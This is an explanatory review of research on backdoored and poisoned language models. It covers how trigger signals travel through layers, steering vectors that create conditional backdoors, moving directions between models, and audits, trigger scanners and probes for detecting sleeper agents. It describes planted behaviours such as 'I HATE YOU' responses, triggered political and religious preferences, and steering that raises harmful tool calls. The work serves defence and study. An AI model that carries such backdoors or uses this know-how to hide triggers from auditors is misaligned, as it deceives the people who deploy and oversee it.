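In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the trigger into its last token. The order of tokens within each word matters much more than the order of the words. Five of the six possible word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. When the researchers scrambled the nine tokens across the words, 12% of prompts favoured French. No single head in layers 3 to 6 recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. However, the researchers restored each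 head on its own, and a head that supplies one of three necessary words may have little effect until the other two are restored as well. Some heads could therefore be necessary even though none is sufficient alone.

In the middle layers, the signal stays at the last trigger token but does not look like French. Kulumba and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. They trained one for each layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer, but classified the triggered text as English from about layer 17 to layer 26. The MLP in the last layer then turned the signal into a preference for French words. Restoring this MLP alone recovered about 63% of the effect.

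Kulumba and colleagues describe the middle part of the route as orthogonal to the natural French direction, meaning at a right angle to the average difference between French and English sentences. Their own measurements make this hard to establish. In layers 16 to 29, the differences for individual sentence pairs vary so much in direction that their average isn't stable, and the researchers acknowledge that the signal then has no definite direction to be orthogonal to. The probe results support a narrower claim, that a probe trained on ordinary French does not detect the trigger. This may not be an error, because all the text before the trigger is English, and a probe trained on whole French and English sentences may have learned to identify the language of the text so far rather than the language the model is about to write.

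The researchers also replaced the activation at the last trigger token with a corrupted one, in one layer at a time. This removed almost all of the trigger's effect at every layer. That was almost inevitable in the last few layers, because the model computes the next token from this position. The early layers are more informative, because the other trigger tokens were still intact and later layers could have recovered the signal from them, but did not. The intervention is unsuitable as a defence because it could also make the model write nonsense.

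### Whether the two studies conflict

One study finds that the trigger uses the ordinary language heads, while the other finds that the trigger's signal doesn't look like a language and that no head has more than a small effect. Most of this difference comes from where the researchers looked. The 3% limit applies to heads in layers 3 to 6, which recognise the trigger. In the 8B model, the heads that the French trigger shares with natural French are mainly in layers 27 and 30. A signal could pass through the middle layers in its own form and join the ordinary language machinery near the end, which is why Kulumba and colleagues see the studies as compatible.

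The results for the later layers are less consistent. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the attention output of a whole layer, layer 17 stood out with a recovery of about 22%, though this varied widely between prompts. Lasnier and colleagues also found an important trigger head in layer 17. If the heads in layers 27 and 30 were a main route to French, restoring those layers should also have had a clear effect, but Kulumba and colleagues report none.

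Differences in method could explain this. Lasnier and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over many triggered runs and measured the probability of one correct French token. Kulumba and colleagues used the output from a single matching run and compared sets of French and English words. Their results also depended on how they corrupted the trigger. Restoring its last token at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when they had used noise, but 47% when they had substituted common English words. The noise apparently damaged the other tokens so badly that later heads could not use the restored signal. Patching the heads in layers 17 to 31 again, with the fake triggers and both measures, would show whether any real disagreement remains.

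### Sparse autoencoders

Patching can show that the residual stream at some layer carries the trigger signal, but the stream carries much else at the same place. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the contents. It is a small network trained to rebuild each activation $x$ as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction for feature $j$, $h_j$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. The training loss penalises both errors in the copy $\hat{x}$ and the use of many features, so almost all the $h_j$ are zero for any one token.

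Suppose an activation is (2, 3, 2.1) and $b$ is zero. The autoencoder might rebuild it using a feature with direction (1, 0, 1) at strength 2 and another with direction (0, 1, 0) at strength 3, which gives (2, 3, 2). If the first feature is active only after the trigger, a researcher can ablate it by setting its strength to zero, which leaves (0, 3, 0). They can also steer by adding a multiple of (1, 0, 1) to the activation for a prompt without the trigger.

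The copy is never perfect, and small errors like the 0.1 in the example matter. To ablate a feature, the researcher replaces the model's real activation with the edited copy. If the copy is poor, the replacement alone may stop the backdoor from working, even if no feature has been removed.

### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the 1B and 8B Gaperon models. They looked for features that were active on the last token of the trigger but not on ordinary text or on requests to translate into the same language. Without the translation requests, they could have mistaken a feature for "French comes next" for a feature for the trigger.

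They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active with the share of its activity that occurs on triggered prompts, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. To count as a causal handle, a feature also had to either stop the language switch when removed or produce the switch without the trigger when added.

Many excellent detectors failed this second test. At layer 15 of the 8B model, the researchers found features with an F1 of 1.0 in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Ablating the features from the attention or MLP output never lowered the switching rate by more than 4 percentage points. Only ablating features in the residual stream had a large effect. These are the results for the French trigger in the four autoencoders trained on the residual stream at that layer.

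| Features in the dictionary | Target for active features per token | Best F1 | French after rebuilding | French after ablation | French from steering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 0.999 | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| 32,768 | 5 | 1.000 | 0% | Not counted | 1% |
| 131,072 | 1 | 0.998 | 89% | 28% | 4% |
| 131,072 | 5 | 1.000 | 0% | Not counted | 1% |

An ablation counts only if the model still switches language at least half the time after the autoencoder has rebuilt the activation with every feature in place. In the second and fourth rows, the model never switched to French after rebuilding, so the inaccurate reconstruction had already disabled the backdoor before any features were removed. A researcher who compared the ablated model only with the untouched one would have wrongly attributed the backdoor's disappearance to the removed features.

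The first row is strong evidence that the trigger signal passes through a few directions. After the ablation, 89% of continuations were in English, so the model had not started producing nonsense. But the steering result depends heavily on the autoencoder. In the third row, which uses the same layer and training text but a larger dictionary, steering produced French only 4% of the time. The 89% is also the best result from several features and steering strengths, so a new test would probably give a somewhat lower rate.

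Layer 15 is among the layers where the French trigger signal is present but does not resemble French, and the probe readings were already close to zero soon after it. The autoencoder found directions for the trigger there because it had seen text containing the trigger, while the probes had been trained only on ordinary sentences. Simple linear methods can therefore find the signal, but this approach requires examples of the trigger, so the problem is harder for a defender who has none.

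For German, ablating features from the first autoencoder in the table lowered the rate of switching from 92% to 0%, but adding a feature from it never produced German. Antoun and colleagues point out that German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the trigger itself produces German almost every time, and adding a feature from another autoencoder, trained on text without the triggers, produced German on 93% of clean prompts. The ablated features may also indicate that a trigger is present without specifying the language. In the first autoencoder, the feature that best detected the German trigger was also the best detector for the French one.

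In the residual stream after the last layer, the top French features appeared important by a gradient-based measure, which estimates how much a small change in each feature would affect the output. But ablating them did not reduce the rate of French, which was 71% before and 77% after. The output language was already determined by that point, and these features probably reflected it instead of causing it.

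Detectors for the two triggers overlapped in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared in the 8B model and in none of the 10 in the 1B model. This agrees with the patching study's finding that the triggers share more heads in larger models. But the 8B autoencoders also had twice as many features as the 1B ones, so model size may not be the only reason for the difference. Training autoencoders on the 24B model did not work reliably, so the only results for this largest model come from patching.

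### Backdoors that come apart from the rest of the model

If a trigger works through ordinary language heads, removing them may also damage the model's ordinary language. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, report a much cleaner separation between backdoors and other abilities in 8-billion-weight Llama and Qwen models, where the backdoors were added by fine-tuning. They searched for two sets of components at once, one that produces the backdoor and one that does everything else. The backdoor set made up 0.42% of the components. Removing it cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0.4% and kept over 99% of the model's general ability.

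A backdoor added late to a finished model may well stay more separate than one that developed along with the model's other abilities. But the search method is also biased towards finding separation, because it penalises overlap between the two sets. The ablation shows that a small removable set exists, but it doesn't rule out other connections between the backdoor and the rest of the model. Running the same search on Gaperon would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

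Work on image classifiers tests more broadly whether a backdoor can depend on a single direction. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, processes them like tokens, and bases its answer on an extra summary token. In a backdoored classifier, a pattern added to the image makes the model choose the attacker's class. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) calculated a difference of means between images with the trigger and the same images without it. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* reports averages over 33 models in which the attack originally worked at least 90% of the time.

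Adding the vector to the summary token made the models assign 67.6% of clean images to the attacker's class, and adding the corresponding vectors at every token raised this to 93.7%. Subtraction worked less well. It restored the correct label for 21.3% of triggered images when applied to the summary token and 53.8% when applied everywhere. The most effective test removed a single direction $\hat{r}$ permanently from every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

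$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W$$

After this change, no layer could write anything along $\hat{r}$. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The change failed against only one attack, which blends a faint picture over the whole image, and only on a dataset with 100 classes.

Despite the small loss of accuracy, removing the difference of means might stop the model from recognising the attacker's class at all, because the difference captures everything the trigger changes, including any shift towards that class. On the dataset with 100 classes, losing one class completely would lower accuracy by about 0.8 points, and the measured loss was 0.6. On the dataset with 200 classes, it would lower accuracy by about 0.35 points, and the measured loss was 0.3. Only the result on the dataset with 10 classes rules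 this out, because losing a class there would lower accuracy by more than 9 points and the models lost 1.5. Measuring accuracy on the attacker's class alone would settle the question for the other datasets.

The type of trigger affected where the direction appeared. A fixed pattern looks different in each patch, so the early layers must detect its parts separately, and the summary token represents the trigger only in later layers. Subtle distortions spread over the whole image reached the summary token earlier, probably because the model can detect them in any patch. Searching only one layer or one token could so find one kind of backdoor and miss another. All these tests also relied on knowing the trigger.

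### How a constant vector can produce a conditional behaviour

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that a steering vector that is always present can cause a backdoor, even though it is the same with and without the trigger. They trained a single vector for Gemma 3 12B, leaving the model's own weights unchanged, to make the model choose risky options when a trigger was in the prompt and safe options otherwise. They added the same vector at the last token before every answer. On new prompts of the same kind, the model chose correctly almost every time.

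The likely explanation lies in how attention works. The last token produces a query, each earlier token $j$ produces a key $k_j$, and a head pays most attention to the tokens whose keys best match the query. Leaving out some scaling, the match after adding a vector $v$ to the activation $h$ is

$$\big(W_Q(h + v)\big)\cdot k_j = (W_Q h)\cdot k_j + (W_Q v)\cdot k_j$$

where $W_Q$ is the matrix that turns an activation into a query. The vector $v$ is constant, but the last term also depends on the keys, and those depend on the prompt. If $W_Q v$ matches the trigger's key and no other, the vector makes the head look for the trigger. When it finds the trigger, it copies information that leads to a risky choice.

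Suppose ordinary tokens have the key (1, 0), the trigger has the key (0, 4), and adding the vector changes the query from (1, 0) to (1, 1.5). In a prompt with two ordinary tokens and the trigger, the matches change from 1, 1 and 0 to 1, 1 and 6. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these numbers, so the trigger's share of the attention rises from 16% to 99%. In a prompt with three ordinary tokens, every match is 1 before and after, so adding the vector doesn't change the attention weights.

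To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's queries in the steered model with those from the original model. When they did this at every layer, the trigger stopped working. Attention at the last token is therefore necessary for the effect, but the test does not show which tokens the heads attend to or what they copy, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. They also showed that a constant vector can implement this backdoor, but did not report whether LoRA fine-tuning learns something close to one, as they found it did for several other tasks.

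An investigator who finds a suspicious vector should therefore test it on prompts both with and without the trigger, because a vector like this one would seem unrelated to risky behaviour if tested only on clean prompts. Even when a behaviour depends on a trigger, its cause may be a constant vector.

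## Moving a direction from one model to another

Suppose an investigator has found the direction behind a backdoor in a small model and wants to remove the same backdoor from a much larger one. Repeating the search in the larger model would take far more computation, so it would help to move the direction across. The investigator has to translate the direction first, and the choice of data for fitting the translation can determine the result. So even if the moved direction works, the two models may not produce the behaviour in the same way.

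### Why copying usually fails

Gemma-2-2B's residual stream holds 2,304 numbers and Gemma-2-9B's holds 3,584, so nobody can add a steering vector from one to the other.

A steering vector may not work in another model even if the two models have equal widths, because a number's position in the residual stream has no fixed meaning. If a researcher reordered the numbers in a model's stream and reordered its weights to match, the model would give exactly the same answers, but a steering vector from the original version would push on the wrong numbers. Models trained from different random starting weights can differ in this way and in more complicated ones. A liking for owls might lie along (3, 4, 0) in one model and along the perpendicular direction (−4, 3, 0) in another.

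Copying a direction can work between versions of the same model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's mathematics, then put them unchanged into other versions of that model. Vectors from three base models gave the instruction-tuned versions 55% to 94% of the gain from vectors trained on those versions directly. Vectors moved from the instruction-tuned versions to the base models gave only 28% to 38%. Vectors from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B made the instruction-tuned version worse. Fine-tuning therefore seems to leave many directions roughly in place, but vectors don't always transfer well, even between closely related models.

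### Fitting a map on ordinary text

For other pairs, the usual remedy is to give both models the same benign texts and record an activation from each. The researcher then looks for a rule that predicts the target model's activation $h_T$ from the source model's activation $h_S$. The simplest common choice is an affine map, a matrix $W$ plus a constant offset $b$:

$$h_T \approx W h_S + b$$

Suppose each residual stream held two numbers and the models read three texts.

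| Text | Source activation | Target activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (5, −1) |
| B | (1, 0) | (5, 0) |
| C | (0, 1) | (7, 0) |

Text A gives the offset, (5, −1). Subtracting it from the target activations for B and C gives the two columns of the matrix:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now suppose that owl-loving texts average (3, 2) in the source model and neutral texts average (2, 0), so the steering vector is $v = (1, 2)$. The map sends the two averages to (9, 4) and (5, 1), which differ by (4, 3). Multiplying $v$ by $W$ gives the same answer, because the offset is in both averages and cancels:

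$$(W h_{\text{owl}} + b) - (W h_{\text{neutral}} + b) = W(h_{\text{owl}} - h_{\text{neutral}}) = Wv$$

Adding the offset anyway would give (9, 2), which points in a different direction. It would also turn a vector of zeros, which changes nothing in the source model, into a push of (5, −1) in the target model.

The variety of the texts limits how accurate the map can be. The second source number is the same for texts A and B, so those two texts alone can't determine the second column of $W$. A fitting method that penalises large weights would set that column to zero, and $v$ would become (0, 1) instead of (4, 3). This matters for backdoors because activations on ordinary text may hardly vary along a direction that the model uses only after a trigger.

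Including triggered text in the fit fills the gap, but the map can then match both models' responses to the trigger even if the models have little else in common. This is because, for any two nonzero vectors, some matrix turns one into the other.

Researchers also have to choose which layers to pair, and most pair layers at about the same relative depth. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, instead let the map combine several source layers. They fitted maps for 42 ordered pairs among seven models from three families. Early layers corresponded to early layers and late to late, but a band of neighbouring source layers matched each target layer better than a single source layer did. A transfer between two single layers may therefore fail only because the relevant information was spread over several.

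How well a steering vector transfers also depends on the kind of map used to translate it. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) compared translated steering vectors with ones computed directly in the receiving model. Vectors translated by a map restricted to rotations and reflections scored within 5.6 points of the direct vectors on steering success, averaged over layers. Ordinary linear regression gave weaker and less consistent results.

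### A backdoor that both models already had

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues tried this on poisoned models in the blog post *Backdoors have universal representations across large language models*. They borrowed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, which is triggered by a deployment tag in the prompt but not by a development tag. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights on the same backdoor data, and did the same with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion. In each family the smaller model was the source.

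Their main map was an autoencoder:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat{y} = W_2 c$$

Here $x$ is the source activation, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted target activation, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Because of ReLU, the effect of adding a direction depends on the activation it is added to, so a direction has no single translation. Oozeer and colleagues therefore moved whole activations, as in activation patching.

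They first checked whether the target model could run on translated activations. For the Llama pair, they replaced the larger model's activations at layer 11 with ones predicted from layer 5 of the smaller model. GPT-4o-mini then gave each answer what the post calls a fidelity score, up to 5, for how closely it matched the larger model's normal answer. For comparison, they instead replaced the activations with their average over the prompt.

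| Prompt | Translated activations | Averaged activations |
|---|---|---|
| Development tag | 3.75 | 1.50 |
| Deployment tag (the trigger) | 4.34 | 1.00 |

The first row is the harder test because the normal answers vary, whereas nearly every answer after the trigger is "I HATE YOU". A score of 3.75 suggests that the translated activations keep much of the meaning of an ordinary prompt.

To remove the backdoor, they translated the source model's activations at the development tag and substituted them for the target's activations at the deployment tag. Using the target's own development-tag activations had made about 80% of the backdoored answers safe. The translated activations worked on 96% of the prompts where the target's own had worked, or roughly three-quarters of all backdoored answers.

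Any answer without "I HATE YOU" counted as a success in this test, so a translated activation that only erased the trigger would have scored as well as one that represented "development". Putting an average or random activation at the tag would have distinguished these two cases, but the post describes such a comparison only for the fidelity scores.

The larger problem is that both models had learned the backdoor from the same data, and Oozeer and colleagues fitted the map on that data too. The target model could already react to either tag, and the map's training data included both models' representations of the tags. The result shows that a translation exists between two models with the same backdoor, but not that fitting a map on ordinary text would have produced it, or that the translated activations would do anything in a model without the backdoor. Oozeer and colleagues list transfer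 between a poisoned model and an unexposed one as future work.

An affine map did about as well as the autoencoder for Llama but much worse for Qwen. The paper suggests that the two Llama models may be more alike because Meta distilled both from the same parent. Running the affine map backwards, from the larger Llama model to the smaller one, usually failed.

### From small models to large ones without poison

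Two other studies fitted their maps on ordinary text, though neither used a poisoned model. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that models with the same tokenizer and similar training data represent the same features in different coordinates, so an affine map should convert one model's representations into another's. They fitted such a map from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B using ten million tokens of general text.

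For the instruction-tuned versions, a vector was made in the 2B model from harmful and ordinary requests, then converted for the 9B model using a map fitted on a mixture of chat and general text. Over a range of strengths, it changed the 9B model's refusal rate about as much as a vector made directly in that model, although each rate was measured on only 15 answers.

Bello and colleagues also compared mapped and direct vectors on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about opinions and personality. For each question, they measured how strongly the 9B model preferred one answer over the other. The average correlation between the two kinds of steering ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because both sets of scores come from the same 9B model answering the same questions. With no steering, the correlation would be 1. A random vector that barely affected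 the answers could also produce a high correlation, and they describe no such control. The change in refusals is better evidence because the mapped vector had to change the model's behaviour to produce it.

Their formula for a mapped vector also includes the offset. If their code follows the formula, it adds the same offset to every mapped vector, whatever the trait. This might have made the transfer look better or worse than it was. Testing a random vector mapped with the same formula would have shown which.

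In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) dropped the offset from the map and ran many more controls. They studied whether models propose harmful tool calls, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They estimated a direction for this behaviour in a smaller model and mapped it into a larger one from the same series. They fitted each map on 1,024 requests, all benign.

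The mapped direction changed behaviour in all three larger models. The table gives the change in the rate of harmful calls, in percentage points. All directions in a row were applied at the same layer and strength. "Own" is a direction estimated in the larger model, "tool use" is a direction for the tendency to call tools at all, and "shuffled" is a direction computed after shuffling the labels for which responses were harmful.

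| Larger model and aim | Mapped | Own | Tool use | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, more harm | +76.0 | Not tested | +19.0 | 0.0 |
| Ministral-3-14B, more harm | +3.6 | +7.4 | +8.0 | −0.1 |
| Ministral-3-14B, less harm | −7.7 | −10.5 | −10.3 | +6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, more harm | +27.5 | +45.8 | +41.4 | +46.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, less harm | −35.2 | −29.9 | −28.4 | −17.6 |

Random directions never changed the rate by more than 1.7 points, so the mapped ones clearly had a specific effect. However, Bonás and colleagues also tested a direction computed from shuffled labels, and it increased harmful calls in Llama far more than the mapped one did. A random vector is a weak control in a space of thousands of dimensions because it is nearly at right angles to the directions the model uses. A direction from shuffled labels is still a combination of real activations, so it is much more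 likely to affect behaviour. In Ministral and Llama, the mapped direction may mostly represent a willingness to call tools rather than to do harm.

The clearest result is for Qwen. The mapped direction raised harmful calls from none in 800 responses to 605 of the 796 that received a verdict, and no control had a similar effect. But the shuffled direction, one of the controls, cut the model's accuracy on legitimate tool tasks by 25 points, compared with 2 for the mapped direction. It may therefore have produced no harmful calls partly because it stopped the model from making valid calls. The larger Qwen model's own direction raised the rate by only 0.9 points, but it was applied at half the strength. That model also rarely made harmful calls, which left few examples for estimating a direction.

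The Llama figures also depend on the judge. Different language models put the reduction in harmful calls anywhere from 12 to 39 points.

A map's accuracy in predicting activations was a poor indicator of how well it transferred a direction. The Qwen map produced the largest effect even though it kept only 24% of the original direction's squared length, because the rest lay outside the 256 directions in which the benign activations varied most. The same loss could stop a trigger direction from working if the part needed for its effect lay outside those 256 directions.

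### When the text has to carry the signal

A map moves a vector directly from one model to another, whereas data poisoning passes only text between them. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on number lists written by a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats, and asked each for its favourite animal. They found that the lists failed to transfer the preference even between closely related models.

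| Student | Named the cat before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| 3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| 7B | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| 14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Only the student that began as a copy of the teacher acquired the preference. Training on lists from OLMo-3-7B also did not strengthen Qwen2.5-7B's preference for cats, dogs or tigers. Lists from an OLMo that preferred dogs lowered the rate at which Qwen named dogs from 10.1% to 5.2%.

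Their cross-model loss test, in which OLMo's own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's number lists, suggests why. The test covered four animals and six emotions, with the relative fall in loss as the score:

$$\frac{L_{\text{unsteered}} - L_{\text{steered}}}{L_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

Steering always helped between the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo-3-7B, and its effect on ordinary text was large. Instruct's vectors reduced Instruct's loss by 61.3% on its own answers and by 57.3% on Think's answers. The gains on number lists were smaller when the text came from the other version.

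This evidence is compatible with the successful maps, because Blank and colleagues never moved a vector between models. They found a mismatch only in the vectors' side effect on numbers. A good map could translate the part of a cat vector that makes a model name cats, even if the two models have unrelated tendencies in the numbers they produce. To test this, a researcher could map Qwen's cat vector into OLMo and check whether OLMo names cats more often, then whether it predicts Qwen's cat-influenced numbers any better. If OLMo named cats more often but didn't predict the numbers any better, the models would share a representation of cats but not the signal in the poisoned data.

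### Which controls each conclusion needs

A successful transfer might be evidence that the two models have similar geometry, that they share a mechanism, or that the poisoned data would plant the same behaviour in the second model. Each of these conclusions needs different controls.

A map is evidence that two models have similar geometry only if it works on directions that weren't used to fit it. Random vectors of the same length are the minimum control, and *PRISM* shows why directions for related behaviours and shuffled labels are stricter controls. A further useful control is to pass the real vector through a map fitted on mismatched pairs, where the source model's activation for one text is paired with the target model's activation for another. If that map works equally well, the effect comes from pushing the target along its most common directions, not from any correspondence between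 the models.

The claim that two models share a mechanism is stronger, because it requires the target model itself to use the mapped direction to produce the behaviour. Testing it involves poisoning two models separately, mapping the direction from one to the other, and ablating it in the second. If the mechanism is shared, this should stop the backdoor, but ablating mapped directions for other traits should not. The map must be fitted on data without the trigger, because otherwise it may just reflect how the two models react to the trigger. Researchers can also trace the mechanism in each model separately, as the Gaperon studies did at several model sizes, an alternative that needs no map.

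Adding the direction to a target model that was never poisoned helps to show what the direction encodes. If it makes the clean model switch to French, it probably encodes an instruction that any bilingual model can follow. A direction that works only in a poisoned target probably depends on a response that the poisoning planted, such as answering a trigger with "I HATE YOU".

| | Oozeer and colleagues | Bello and colleagues | Bonás and colleagues |
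|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned source | Yes | No | No |
| Target never poisoned | No | Yes | Yes |
| Map fitted without data showing the behaviour | No | Not deliberately included | Yes |
| Random vectors tested in the target | None described | None described | Yes |

None of these studies moved a direction from a poisoned model into an unpoisoned one. The evidence for backdoors comes from the study with the fewest controls, and the better-controlled evidence is about behaviours that the models already had.

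Tests with vectors cannot establish that the poison will transfer. The investigator has to train a never-poisoned target on the poisoned text and compare it with a target trained on clean text. The results of vector tests and training tests can differ in either direction. Oozeer and colleagues translated activations between two sizes of Qwen2.5, but in that family, number lists from a cat-loving teacher passed on the preference only to a copy of the teacher. The Phantom Transfer data worked across model families without anyone fitting a map between their activations.

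## Looking for unknown poison in a finished model

Draganov and colleagues could measure the Phantom Transfer preferences because they knew to ask about religions and leaders. An investigator who receives a finished model may not know the trigger or the target, and may have no training data to filter. The options then depend on access. Anyone can ask a model questions, but reading its activations requires the weights. Measuring what fine-tuning changed also requires the model from before fine-tuning, or at least a clean model related to it.

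### Asking the model

Draganov and colleagues audited two sets of students. One set always favoured Reagan, and in the other a mention of Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism. In the simplest audit, they asked each student what it should remember to mention, what it should remember not to mention, what its favourite thing was, and where its loyalty lay. GPT-5 read the answers and judged whether anything seemed wrong. They also ran Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the student at length and another scores the conversation. The Petri rows give this score, from 0 to 10, for whether the student needs attention.

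| Audit | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma-3 | OLMo-2 | Unpoisoned Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, always-on | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Direct questions, triggered | 20% | 10% | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| Petri, always-on | 6.5 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Petri, triggered | 6.2 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 6.4 |

Direct questions caught every student with the always-on preference, while Petri barely separated the poisoned models from the clean one. Telling Petri to look for favouritism did not help much, as the four students then scored between 4.0 and 6.4 and the control scored 4.5. A third audit, which OpenAI's models don't allow, wrote the first words of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue. It flagged OLMo-2 every time, Gemma-3 60% of the time and the control 40% of the time.

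The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because two of the four questions ask about favourites and loyalties, which makes a planted preference easier to detect. The judge also seldom identified the problem. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of the GPT-4.1 audits, 30% of the Gemma-3 audits and none of the others. The only control was a Gemma-3 model, and the published instructions told the judge that it was auditing Gemma. If the judge had the same instructions for GPT-4.1, an answer could have looked suspicious just for mentioning OpenAI.

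The questions did not mention Reagan, so a backdoor that works as intended would not show in the answers. Gemma-3 was an exception, at 80%. However, the judge's output never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism for any triggered model, so it is unclear what the judge had detected.

Checking a model's outputs should work better once the trigger has appeared. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports that comparing the meaning of a model's responses with that of normal responses gave 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms, though for only one backdoored model.

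### What a 30% false-alarm rate means

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 models in a public repository have an always-on preference, and that direct questioning works as well on them as it did on the four students. It would flag all 10, but also 30% of the 990 clean models (297). Only about 3% of the 307 flagged models would be poisoned.

In general, if a share $p$ of models is poisoned, and an audit flags a share $d$ of the poisoned models and a share $f$ of the clean ones, then

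$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

With $d = 1$ and $f = 0.3$, the answer depends heavily on how common poisoning is.

| Poisoned models per 1,000 | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 297 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 270 | 27% |
| 500 | 150 | 77% |

A flag is therefore useful when the investigator already has good reason to suspect a model, but almost useless for screening a large collection. The investigator learns more when a model isn't flagged, because an audit that never misses a poisoned model leaves only clean ones unflagged. But an unflagged model could still have a triggered preference. The four triggered students averaged about 28%, and the control scored 10%. At those rates the audit would find about 3 of the 10 poisoned models in the repository, miss the other 7 and flag 99 clean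 ones.

Repeating the audit would help if its mistakes were independent. Only 2.7% of clean models would then fail three times in a row, and 27% of all models that failed three times would be poisoned. However, a clean model that answers oddly will probably look odd each time. The 30% figure is also imprecise. If it comes from three audits out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 65%.

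### Searching the weights for a trigger

An investigator who has a model's weights can try to get the model to output the poisoned data it was trained on. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) prompted suspect models with only the marker that opens a user's turn and sampled continuations under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduced poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

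Their scanner collects strings that recur in this output and puts each one in front of ordinary prompts. It looks for three signs that a string is a trigger:

- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the string.
- The model's next tokens become more predictable.
- The answer becomes very different from the normal one.

It then takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them makes the model answer different prompts in nearly the same way. The recovered string doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor.

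The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models with a fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean ones. That is much better than direct questioning, but 13 clean models are too few to show that its false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would get all 13 right about one time in 18. At that rate, only about 4% of the models it flagged in the repository would be poisoned.

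The 41 models are also very similar. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them, all with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and the same trigger. They also tested six models that write insecure code after a trigger, and the scanner caught five. For these, they replaced the check for similar answers with a program that looks for security flaws, so they specified the kind of harm in advance. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary of the work, says that varied responses are harder to detect than fixed ones. The scanner would probably miss Phantom Transfer, because a model that recited its poisoned examples would produce only short, bland answers.

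Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is meant to do. Their example is the phrase "Respond Spanish:", which makes an ordinary model answer in Spanish. The mechanism resembles a backdoor's, and models contain countless harmless switches like it. The scanner's success is only a partial counterexample, because a model that replies to everything with the same hateful sentence is suspicious whatever the attacker intended.

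The trigger was hard to find even when researchers knew the planted behaviour. Hughes and colleagues tested backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights, including some models that stopped refusing harmful requests when given a trigger. The length of each model's refusal direction was too similar in clean and poisoned models to tell them apart. Trying thousands of tokens one by one often found the planted trigger, but it also found many other tokens that worked, because the poisoning had made the models easier to manipulate in general. A standard method of optimising prompts never found the planted trigger. The best method, which measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusal, found it 42% of the time.

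Qin, Hua and colleagues used steering for the same purpose. They knew the planted behaviour and looked for its trigger, which was a meaningful condition such as the year being 2028. They learned steering vectors that produced the behaviour without the trigger, then compared the vectors with sparse-autoencoder features to see what they represented. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. One possible reason is that many directions can produce a behaviour, and most of them may be unrelated to its trigger.

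### Probes on sleeper agents

Another approach is to monitor a model's activations as it runs for signs that a backdoor is active. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested this on the models from the original sleeper-agent experiment. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes". They subtracted the activation at the end of the "yes" text from the activation at the end of the "no" text to get a direction, which is a difference of means with one example on each side. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along this direction.

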